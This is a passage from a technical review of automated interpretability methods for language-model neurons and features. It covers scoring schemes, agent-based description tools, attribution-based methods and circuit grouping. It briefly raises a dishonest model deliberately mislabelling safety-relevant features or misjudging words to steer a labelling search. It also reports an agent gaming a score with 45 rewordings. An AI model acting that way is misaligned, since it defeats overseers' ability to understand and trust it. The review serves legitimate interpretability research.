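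On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The comparison isn't quite even, because the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron while the expert made about three, and the simulator had trained on automatic descriptions much like the ones it was grading. With an ordinary prompted simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 against 0.34, but the drop in both averages shows how much a score depends on the simulator. Comparing 0.61 with the average of 0.15 that Choi and colleagues cite for the original GPT-2 work would be a mistake.

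The team acknowledges that a fine-tuned simulator may also learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would share. Feldhus and Kopf extend this worry to simulators in general. A high score may come from a good description or from the simulator's own skill at spotting patterns, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers have still continued to train explainers. *SAEExplainer* (2026) starts from Neuronpedia's descriptions and then uses activations to guide a second stage of training.

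### What the explainer sees

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, EleutherAI's main work on the subject, includes its full prompt. The prompt instructs the explainer to summarise the patterns in the texts, keep the answer short and not list possible interpretations. It then gives 40 exemplars of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their activations listed underneath. In a practice example, the highlighted phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

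Researchers disagree about the best format. Bills and colleagues put a number next to every token. Choi and colleagues found that highlighting worked better, but *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found numbers slightly better. The differences are small enough that the format probably matters less than the choice of exemplars.

In the Texas sentence, only "capital" would be highlighted, so the explainer would have to guess which earlier words, if any, mattered. The prompt in *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) at least includes the fact that a neuron's activation can depend only on earlier words. That rules out "is", but choosing between "Texas" and "grew" would take further evidence, such as input attributions.

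The prompt usually contains no texts where the component is inactive, such as "The firm raised capital in March". It may also leave out the words that caused the component to activate. With 32-token exemplars, a state's name 40 tokens before "capital" would be cut off, and EleutherAI's team expects its pipeline to miss features that depend on such distant words.

Exemplars can mislead in another way if they all come from the top of the activation range. For one feature, the top exemplars led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. Exemplars from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting description identified active texts with 93% accuracy instead of 74%. Wider samples did better on average, but they can also hide the pattern. For a second feature, the top exemplars led to a good description about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while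 a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

### Pruning an exemplar

There is a way to find out which earlier words matter without gradients. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) prunes each exemplar to the shortest stretch of text that still activates the neuron. The method starts with the token where the activation is highest and adds the preceding tokens one at a time. After each addition it runs the model again, and it stops when

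activation on the shortened text / activation on the full text ≥ 0.5

In the Texas sentence, the full activation at "capital" is 6. The imaginary component responds only when the text names a state, so "capital", "its capital", "and its capital" and so on would each give 0. Only the sixth run, which restores "Texas", would pass the threshold. This could show the explainer that the text has to reach back to the state.

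Pruning measures a real change in the activation, so it avoids the approximation errors of gradients. But the shortened text has to be continuous, so it still contains "grew", "fast", "and" and "its", and the result doesn't show that they are irrelevant. The threshold also hides weaker influences. If an earlier word raised the activation from 4 to 6, pruning would remove it, because 4 is already more than half of 6. Reaching a word 200 tokens back would also take about 200 runs, while a single backward pass scores every token at once.

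An earlier version, *N2G* (2023), also turns the pruned texts into a tree of tokens, with the activating tokens in the first layer and the context each one requires below it. The tree can predict activations on new texts without a language model, though it is harder to read than a sentence.

To test with less compute whether context matters at all, EleutherAI places the activating token among 19 random tokens and checks whether the feature is still active. Many features in the early layers of GPT-2 stayed active. The highlighted token fully explains why these features activate, so there is no hidden cause for the explainer to miss.

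### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. EleutherAI replaced it with yes-or-no judgements. In detection, a scorer model reads the description and a few short texts and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, every text contains highlighted tokens, some correct and some chosen at random, and the scorer judges whether the highlights fit the description.

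*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares these scores on features of Gemma 2 9B. The costs below are for 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, and the correlations are between rankings:

| Score | Cost | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
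| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 1 | 0.60 |

The cheaper scores agree with human raters about as well as simulation does, though the human sample was small, at 81 descriptions.

A description that identifies the right kind of text can score well on detection even if it is wrong about the token. Fuzzing rewards identifying the right kind of token, so a description can score well there while being vague about the context. For example, a description that began "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the highlighted verbs but couldn't predict which texts would activate the feature, because nearly every text contains such verbs.

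Simulation is a stricter test than fuzzing of whether a description identifies the exact tokens that activate a feature. A description of one feature as active on web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognise that the highlighted text was part of a web address, while the simulator had to predict which part activated the feature.

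The two scores that take less compute would do little to show that "active on the word 'capital'" is too broad, because the inactive texts are random and few of them use the word in any sense. EleutherAI's team acknowledges that random texts can't be used to determine whether a feature depends on a particular context or just a particular token. One remedy would be to draw the inactive texts from those that activate similar features.

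### The four FADE measures

Puri and colleagues argue that no single score is enough, and their evaluation framework, FADE, uses four scores. Later papers have adopted them. One is *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which writes descriptions in a structured language instead of ordinary prose.

Clarity measures whether a description is precise enough to produce new activating texts. An evaluator model writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare the component's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts:

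clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the proportion of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation. Clarity is 0.9 when P is 0.95, and 0 when P is 0.5.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts. The evaluator reads texts from across the range of activations and rates whether the described concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. The researchers discard the texts rated partly present. P is then the proportion of pairs in which the text with the concept has a higher activation than the text without it.

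To measure purity, the researchers use the same ratings to check whether the component also activates strongly on texts without the described concept. They rank the texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text that contains the concept, they calculate the share of texts so far that contain it, and purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of four texts contain the concept, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83. For a neuron that activates on both state capitals and chess notation, a description that mentions only the capitals would have low purity, because chess texts would also rank near the top.

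Faithfulness measures the effect on the output. The researchers steer the component with a range of factors while the model continues random texts, and the evaluator judges how many continuations contain the concept:

faithfulness = max(R_best − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share with the component set to zero, and R_best is the highest share at any steering factor. If steering raises the share from 10% to 40%, faithfulness is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. A component that suppresses a concept can score close to zero even if its description is right, because the measure counts only increases.

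Clarity seems to be the best of the four scores at showing that a description leaves out a condition. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were both high because the strongly activating texts contained the word. Clarity was low because the evaluator, given only that word, wrote texts that used it in other senses.

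A description can have these problems and still get a high simulation score. Puri and colleagues applied FADE to Choi and colleagues' Llama descriptions and separately examined the tenth with the highest simulation scores. This group scored only slightly higher on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity.

The measures also favour different sources of evidence. These are averages for one layer of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B:

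| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exemplars, FADE team's prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Top exemplars, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words in the exemplars, by a word-frequency formula | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Tokens whose logits the feature raises | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

A formula that only counts words scored nearly as high as Neuronpedia's language model on clarity and higher on responsiveness. Descriptions based on output tokens had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity, as we would expect if what activates a component differs from its effect on the output.

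### Agents that test and revise descriptions

An explainer given only exemplars can't check its description. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its descriptions using the resulting activations. Several teams have since built agents, language models that choose and run such tests in a loop.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten exemplars and four rival descriptions of a feature. For each description, an agent writes a text that should activate the feature and runs it through the model to see whether it does. The agent then accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries another text. Neuronpedia's method described one feature as active on English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation and narrowed the description to "can't".

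The team tested 120 features from three models, with GPT-5 writing the descriptions for both methods. Generative accuracy, the share of newly written sentences that reach at least half of the feature's highest known activation, averaged 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for the agent. The simulation score rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. Most of the benefit appears when a model has to write activating texts from the description, a task in which descriptions that omit conditions score poorly.

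To handle polysemantic neurons, Liu and colleagues first split each neuron's description into several, about five per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Their agent then rewrites each one for up to five rounds, guided by the simulation scores of earlier versions. This raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. Some gain was to be expected because the agent was optimising the same kind of score the team reports.

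In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) test each description on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. They rank descriptions by seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. The original description of one feature mentioned technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature's activation depended mainly on informal French.

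A revised description came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence that revision helps than they appear, because up to four revisions competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain from using an agent. They first checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this task, and judged 19 inadequate. They then built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model, and compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features. The average of the detection, fuzzing and text-similarity scores was 83.8% for Delphi, 81.6% for the agent and 67.6% for the humans.

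The experts' understanding of the features was probably not that much worse. One expert wrote that a feature was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The human description covers more of the feature's behaviour, but the scorer applied the simpler one more accurately. The agent had access to these scores and learned to optimize for them. On one feature it tried 45 rewordings to gain two percentage points, without running any further tests.

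Parkhamchuk and Payne take the result as weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, so no method can score much higher. The choice of score probably also explains part of the result. Han and colleagues' agent did best on generative accuracy, where precision helps, but Parkhamchuk and Payne didn't use that measure. All of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models might make better use of the tests.

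Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At the lower price, describing the roughly four million public SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $1.6 million. EleutherAI's single-prompt method costs about $200 per million features, or about $800 for the same set.

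## Descriptions written from activations and from attributions

Marked exemplars are good evidence if the marked tokens, or their close neighbours, caused the component to activate. In a language model, that often isn't true beyond the first few layers.

### Distant causes

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues measured how far back in the text the causes of a neuron's activation lie in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer, ran the model on the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents, and kept the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. They calculated input attributions for those texts and checked what share fell on the nearest tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three of the model's 32 layers, and explained less and less of it in later layers.

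A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions. For each layer, the team looked for the neuron that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. In layer 0, that neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half of the time.

The exact shares need some caution. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to the marker that opens every text. The shares exclude this marker, so in those layers they describe only the remaining minority of the attribution. Excluding it seems reasonable, because a marker present in every text can't explain why a neuron is active on one text and not another. The scores also come from the linearised model, so they miss tokens that only affected where attention went. And an explainer usually receives more than eight tokens of context, so its prompt may well include the distant words, though unmarked.

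In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used intervention to test a similar idea on SAE features in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a picture. The attribution scores pointed instead to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature is active only when such pills appear with a frowning face.

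To test the scores, the team began with a blank image, added the original patches in order of importance and recorded how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Ranking the patches by attribution restored it much faster than ranking them by activation. AttnLRP gave the best ranking of the four attribution methods they tried. Attribution even helped slightly with features that were already active in the right place.

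Features like "Despair" seem to be a minority. The team inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches didn't match the attributions. Such features were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The team acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. The 14% figure isn't comparable with the Llama result, which concerns a fixed distance in tokens. Neither experiment tested whether attributions lead to better descriptions.

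### How CircuitLens prepares the evidence

The closest direct test is CircuitLens, a system by Golimblevskaia and colleagues for describing transcoder features. It still uses an explainer but changes the explainer's input.

CircuitLens first samples 100 texts per feature from the whole range of activations. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so the system sorts activations into 20 bins and favours the rare ones:

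weight of one activation = 1 / (number of activations in its bin)^0.9

If one bin holds 10,000 activations and another holds 100, an activation in the smaller bin is about 63 times as likely to enter the sample.

The next step is masking. The system keeps the tokens that contributed unusually strongly through attention heads, along with the tokens on which the feature is active, and removes the rest. With the invented scores for the Texas sentence, the explainer would probably receive something like this:

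`Texas [...] <<<capital>>>`

The dots stand for four or more omitted tokens, and the angle brackets mark the token with the highest activation. Because "grew" has been removed, the explainer no longer has to choose between it and "Texas", but it still needs other texts to determine how far to generalise from "Texas".

Masking alone wouldn't help much with a feature that has several unrelated triggers, so CircuitLens also groups the texts by how the model produced the activation. For each text, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly, and it discards contributors that appear in too few texts. It then compares every pair of texts:

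similarity = contributors in both texts / contributors in either text

If A, B and C contributed to the activation on one text and B, C and D to the activation on another, the texts share two of the four contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. A standard clustering algorithm uses these similarities to group the texts and leaves out any that don't fit a group. In Gemma 2 2B, features had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7.

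The explainer describes one group at a time. Its prompt instructs it to treat the fragments as raw strings and count repeated words and punctuation before generalising. It may also answer that it found no concept. A second prompt merges the group descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is the team's main example of what this can reveal. The texts in each group had something in common, but the masked texts suggested a general pattern that the activations alone did not. The feature was active on words for things that the text had either mentioned explicitly or marked as particular ones, with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". An explainer that looked for a shared topic would have had trouble finding this pattern, because it depends on how a text refers to things rather than what they are.

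### CircuitLens and top exemplars compared

The team scored its descriptions with FADE and compared them with descriptions from Neuronpedia and MaxAct*. MaxAct*, the exemplar method of FADE's developers, shows the explainer 15 texts sampled from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations, and it used a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens. The team first ran CircuitLens on only 24 million tokens, then on the larger dataset with texts from the top of the activation range.

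The table gives average clarity (whether texts written from the description activate the feature) and purity (whether the strongest activations all fit the description) for features of Gemma 2 2B. The CircuitLens figures are for the version that uses only input evidence:

| Layer | Clarity: CircuitLens, 24M tokens | Clarity: CircuitLens, 2.3B | Clarity: MaxAct*, 2.3B | Purity: CircuitLens, 24M | Purity: CircuitLens, 2.3B | Purity: MaxAct*, 2.3B |
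|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 18 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 21 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
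| 23 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On the same 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens had higher clarity than MaxAct* in all ten layers, with an average of 0.60 against 0.43. It also had higher responsiveness (whether the feature is more active on natural texts that contain the described concept) in eight of the ten. CircuitLens had higher purity in five layers and MaxAct* in the other five, including the four deepest.

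With about a hundredth of the data, CircuitLens had lower purity and responsiveness than MaxAct* in every layer and higher clarity in only four layers. The team calls these results competitive, which is fair for clarity but generous for purity and responsiveness. Faithfulness (whether steering the feature makes the concept appear) was about 0.03 for every method, too low to distinguish between them.

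The gain in clarity could have causes other than attribution. CircuitLens also groups the texts, describes each group separately and then merges the results, so the description of a feature with three triggers is more likely to include all three. Its standard sample is 100 texts, compared with the 15 that MaxAct* shows. It prompts for literal words and structures, and descriptions that name actual words make it easier for FADE's evaluator to write activating texts. Shorter texts might also help the explainer, regardless of how the tokens are selected.

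The published comparisons don't separate these factors. A useful control would keep the groups and the prompt but choose the unmasked tokens at random or by activation. The largest clarity gains came in layers 0, 4 and 15. Attribution has the least to add in layer 0, because the model has hardly begun to move information between tokens. I therefore suspect that the prompt and the larger sample produced a good part of the gain in that layer.

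Grouping also has mixed effects. Feature 612 in layer 21 has separate groups for anatomy, expressions with dashes and other medical texts, whereas an explainer given only the top exemplars would tend to report the most common group. But for another feature, active on colour words, the algorithm separated white clothing from green and black containers and left out a grey mouse. The merged description listed colour adjectives, often for clothing, and adjectives for materials. MaxAct* had produced nearly the same description in fewer words.

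The additional work takes about 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, after 5 hours of preparation. At that rate, the roughly 426,000 features in this set of transcoders would take about 3,400 GPU-hours.

### Token lists from weights

WeightLens, from the same team, explains features from fixed weights alone. It also needs no explainer, because its descriptions are lists of tokens.

For each feature, the method finds the tokens whose embeddings align unusually well with the vector that the feature uses to read from the residual stream. It then adds tokens from earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one. This second step is necessary for features like 8684 in layer 20, which is active on variants of "all". The tokens that align best with its reading vector are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But it receives input from a layer 18 feature that responds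 directly to "all", so the method can add the right token from that earlier feature.

The method then drops the candidates that don't activate the feature by themselves and merges different forms of the same word. This produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

Averaged over ten layers of Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
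|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens token list | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens plus output tokens, rewritten by a language model | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Having a language model rewrite the lists made little difference, so the explainer seems unnecessary for these features. The high clarity isn't very surprising, though, because WeightLens keeps only tokens that activate the feature on their own, and clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate it.

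The drawback of WeightLens is low purity. Neuronpedia describes one feature in layer 3 as active on Python code that uses matplotlib, a plotting library. WeightLens described it with the token "receptor", which does activate the feature but leaves out much of what it responds to. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" is also strongly connected to this one, but WeightLens discarded those words because they don't activate it in isolation.

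For the imaginary "capital" component, WeightLens would produce no description, because "capital" by itself doesn't activate it. Input attributions should be most valuable for components like this, but these components are also hard for every method to describe. When WeightLens failed to produce a validated list for a feature, the feature's Neuronpedia description also tended to score poorly.

Exemplars can be incomplete even when a feature depends on single words. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) inserts candidate tokens into short templates and records which ones activate an SAE feature. For one feature, it found a pattern of location words in several languages, including Italian, Arabic and Thai. Neuronpedia's exemplars didn't include this pattern, so marking them with attributions wouldn't have revealed it.

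WeightLens works only for transcoders, but other teams have used weights to describe neurons and SAE features. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this for neurons and reports more comprehensive descriptions than existing pipelines produce, including the one by Choi and colleagues. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted an SAE feature as readable if the ten tokens most closely tied to it resembled one another in spelling and in embedding, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

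In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features were readable from the input tokens they respond to, but almost none were after the first third of the model. The share of features readable from the output tokens they promote began near zero and passed 50% in the last layer. The absolute shares depend on cutoffs that the team set at the median of one reference layer, but the trends held with other cutoffs.

As predicted, removing a readable feature also changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable unreadable feature did. This held in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. For late features, a list of promoted tokens may therefore be a better summary than a list of activating tokens.

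### Describing what a component does to the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by giving an explainer different kinds of evidence about the same components. One kind was the usual exemplars. Another, which they call VocabProj, comes from multiplying the component's output vector by the matrix that produces the logits:

token scores = output matrix × normalised output vector

The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Computing the scores takes a single multiplication, but they leave out any effect the component has on the output through later layers.

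TokenChange includes those later layers. The team ran the model on 32 random texts, then again with the component fixed at a high activation, and gave the explainer the tokens whose logits had changed most. Neither method uses gradients, but both measure something close to an output contribution. They describe a component's general tendency rather than its effect on a particular text.

The team tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the team steered the component and two random ones while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". A judge then read the three sets of continuations and picked the one that best matched the description, so guessing would be right a third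 of the time.

These are the percentages of descriptions that passed, with the input test first and the output test second:

| Evidence | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features of the residual stream | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features of the MLPs | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features of the residual stream | Llama 3.1 8B chat version, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 57 / 49 | 50 / 35 | 30 / 72 | 86 / 37 |
| VocabProj | 50 / 57 | 21 / 37 | 18 / 64 | 71 / 46 |
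| TokenChange | 45 / 55 | 22 / 40 | 21 / 72 | 74 / 44 |
| All three, in one prompt | 67 / 65 | 56 / 49 | 36 / 71 | 86 / 42 |
| All three, as separate descriptions joined together | 58 / 67 | 32 / 50 | 29 / 75 | 85 / 45 |

Exemplars were better for predicting inputs in every column. Output evidence was generally better for predicting the effects of steering, but not for Llama's SAE features, where exemplars matched TokenChange and beat VocabProj.

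Combining the evidence usually worked best. For Gemma's residual-stream features, it improved both scores by about ten points over the best single source. The main exception was neurons, where Choi and colleagues' descriptions, selected from many candidates by simulation score, passed the input test 90% of the time, more often than any combination. However, they passed the output test only 39% of the time. Several of the output results are not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so even the better descriptions often failed to identify the effect of steering.

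Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better for predicting inputs, while joining the finished descriptions worked better for predicting outputs. Having a language model condense those descriptions into one coherent statement gave worse results on both tests. A single statement may therefore be the wrong goal for a component whose causes and effects differ.

The team compared exemplar (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions for 100 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects that together gave a fuller account. The descriptions had no clear relation for the remaining 13%. For one feature, the exemplars suggested political events and milestones, while the promoted tokens were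 about days, weeks and months.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues give an example of a feature whose effect is easier to describe than its cause. The feature, in layer 21, is active on "on" and on certain verbs, and it mainly helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". A highlighted "on" would be weak evidence of this effect. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, also list misidentifying such output features as one reason automatic descriptions fail.

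But adding output tokens to CircuitLens on the larger dataset raised its average clarity only from 0.60 to 0.62 and left faithfulness unchanged. The team suggests that steering a single transcoder feature has little effect because other features have similar functions. If so, the faithfulness measure may not detect the improvement.

A feature's effect on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma SAEs were never active on the dataset, so there were no exemplars to describe them from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, or from descriptions of those tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the sampled residual stream features and 9% of the sampled MLP features. In most successful cases, a single token after the opening marker was enough to activate the feature.

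### Using gradients to search for the label

All these methods use gradients or weights as evidence for a label, which is either a list of tokens or a sentence written by a language model. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) instead uses gradients to find the label itself. It keeps the component fixed and changes the description, whereas OpenAI's 2023 experiment adjusted a component to fit its description.

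A word can't change gradually, so the method starts with a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Each token has a probability, and the label's embedding is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

label embedding = Σ pᵢ × (embedding of token i)

The method inserts this embedding into a prompt that asks an evaluator, Llama 3 8B, whether a given word in a text is an example of the concept. The evaluator's probability of answering yes, *m*, predicts whether the feature is active on that word. Because every step is differentiable, the method can calculate how to change each token's share of the label to improve the predictions.

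The method minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × entropy + λ₂ × unnaturalness

The prediction error for a word is −log m if the feature is active and −log(1 − m) if it isn't. For an active word, it is 0.11 if the evaluator gives a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The entropy term, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, pushes the mixture towards a single token. An even split between "animal" and "rabbit" has an entropy of 0.69, while "animal" alone has an entropy of 0. The last term penalises tokens to which the evaluator assigns a low probability at that place in the prompt. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

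Schulz and Fallows tried this on artificial features that were 1 on the right words and 0 elsewhere. A feature for animals got the label "animal" after about 500 steps, and a feature for numbers got "number". A feature for Chinese text got the label "中文", which means "Chinese", even though the prompt was in English. A feature for mammals got the label "mamm", which is recognisable but not a complete word.

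The mammal feature had failed on the first attempt, when the method settled on "animal". The training data contained few animals that weren't mammals, so the broader label was seldom wrong. The same problem lets "active on the word 'capital'" score well on random texts, and gradient descent doesn't avoid it. The team fixed it by adding more non-mammals, which they could do only because they already knew the right answer. A feature for palindromes failed for a different reason. The evaluator couldn't recognise palindromes even when it had the correct label, so the search got no reward for finding that label and ended with "a".

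The potential advantage of this method is that it never asks a language model to propose a label. A model with bad intentions might deliberately write poor labels for features that matter to safety. However, the method relies on a model to judge whether words fit, and a dishonest evaluator could presumably steer the search by giving wrong answers.

Schulz and Fallows are doubtful about their method's prospects. Many features, such as the "capital" component, need more than one token to describe. Each feature requires its own optimisation, which takes a relatively large amount of compute, and they adjusted the settings separately for each test. They also expect direct prompting to become harder to beat as language models improve. They have since stopped developing the method, which did not perform as well as they had hoped.

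## Describing groups of components in a traced circuit

Each description so far covers one component across many texts. To explain a single answer, researchers need to describe the many components that together produced it. The usual example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model has to identify the state internally.

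### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph is a map of one such computation. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Its nodes are the input tokens, the components active at each position and the likeliest next tokens. Arrows connect earlier nodes to later ones, and each arrow has a weight that estimates a direct contribution:

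weight = activation of the earlier component × ∂(activation of the later one)/∂(activation of the earlier one)

The derivative is computed in a linearised model with the routes through other components blocked. Suppose a neuron for Dallas has an activation of 2, and the derivative of a Texas neuron's activation with respect to it is 1.5. The arrow's weight is then 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the Texas neuron's activation is 4, three quarters of it came directly from the Dallas neuron.

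Graphs of transcoder features also need error nodes, which stand for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. The public library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models that have transcoders. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs reveal a model's steps only partially. One reason is these errors, and another is that attention is frozen, so the graphs don't show why a head attended where it did.

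Even after pruning, the graphs are too large to read. For the Dallas prompt, Arora and colleagues were left with 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports 1,182 remaining features in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Researchers therefore group components that play similar roles in the computation into supernodes and name each one. This takes an experienced person one to two hours per graph.

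This step is needed even when the components already have descriptions, because a component's general description may not match its role on one prompt. Arora and colleagues picked 23 of their 257 neurons by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". These descriptions make sense here only to someone who knows what the rest of the circuit does. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

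### How ADAG groups neurons

ADAG, a system that Arora and colleagues released in April 2026, automates both the grouping and the naming. It traces many related prompts, in this case fifty questions about state capitals, and gives each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt. The profile contains the neuron's input attributions and its contributions to the five most likely next tokens.

Two neurons should be in the same group if the same tokens activate them and they push the output the same way. ADAG measures each kind of agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite:

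cos(x, y) = x · y / (length of x × length of y)

It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two similarities by their harmonic mean:

similarity on one prompt = 2AC / (A + C)

A is the similarity of the input attributions, and C is the similarity of the output contributions. The final similarity is the average over the prompts where tracing kept both neurons.

Here are three invented neurons on the Dallas prompt:

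| Neuron | Input attribution from "state" and "Dallas" | Output contribution to "Austin" and "Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Q | 4, 3 | 0, 5 |
| R | 4, 3 | −4, −3 |

For P and Q, the input similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the output similarity is 15 / 25 = 0.6. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 / 1.56, or 0.74. P and R have the same input similarity of 0.96, but their outputs are exactly opposite, so C is 0, which makes the harmonic mean 0.

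This separation matters because P and R would largely cancel each other out if someone steered them together, and their average output contribution would be close to zero. An ordinary mean doesn't reliably separate them. The mean of 0.96 and −1 is −0.02, and one of the alternatives the team tested rescales such values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, P and R would score 0.49 and look moderately similar.

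Spectral clustering then groups the neurons. It treats them as a network in which more similar neurons have stronger links, and gives each neuron a short list of coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together. These coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised graph Laplacian. The k-means algorithm then divides the neurons into groups by distance. The researchers choose the number of groups, and used 64 for the capitals.

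With 64 groups, ADAG put essentially no pair of neurons with entirely opposite output contributions in the same group. Such pairs made up 1.5% of within-group pairs with the rescaled ordinary mean and 10.3% with k-means run directly on the combined profiles. K-means also produced very uneven groups. But ADAG's groups aren't sharply separate. Their silhouette score, which measures whether neurons are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and one alternative scored 0.27.

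All three measures use the attribution profiles or the group sizes. They show that the algorithm does what the team intended, but not that the groups match the steps of the model's computation.

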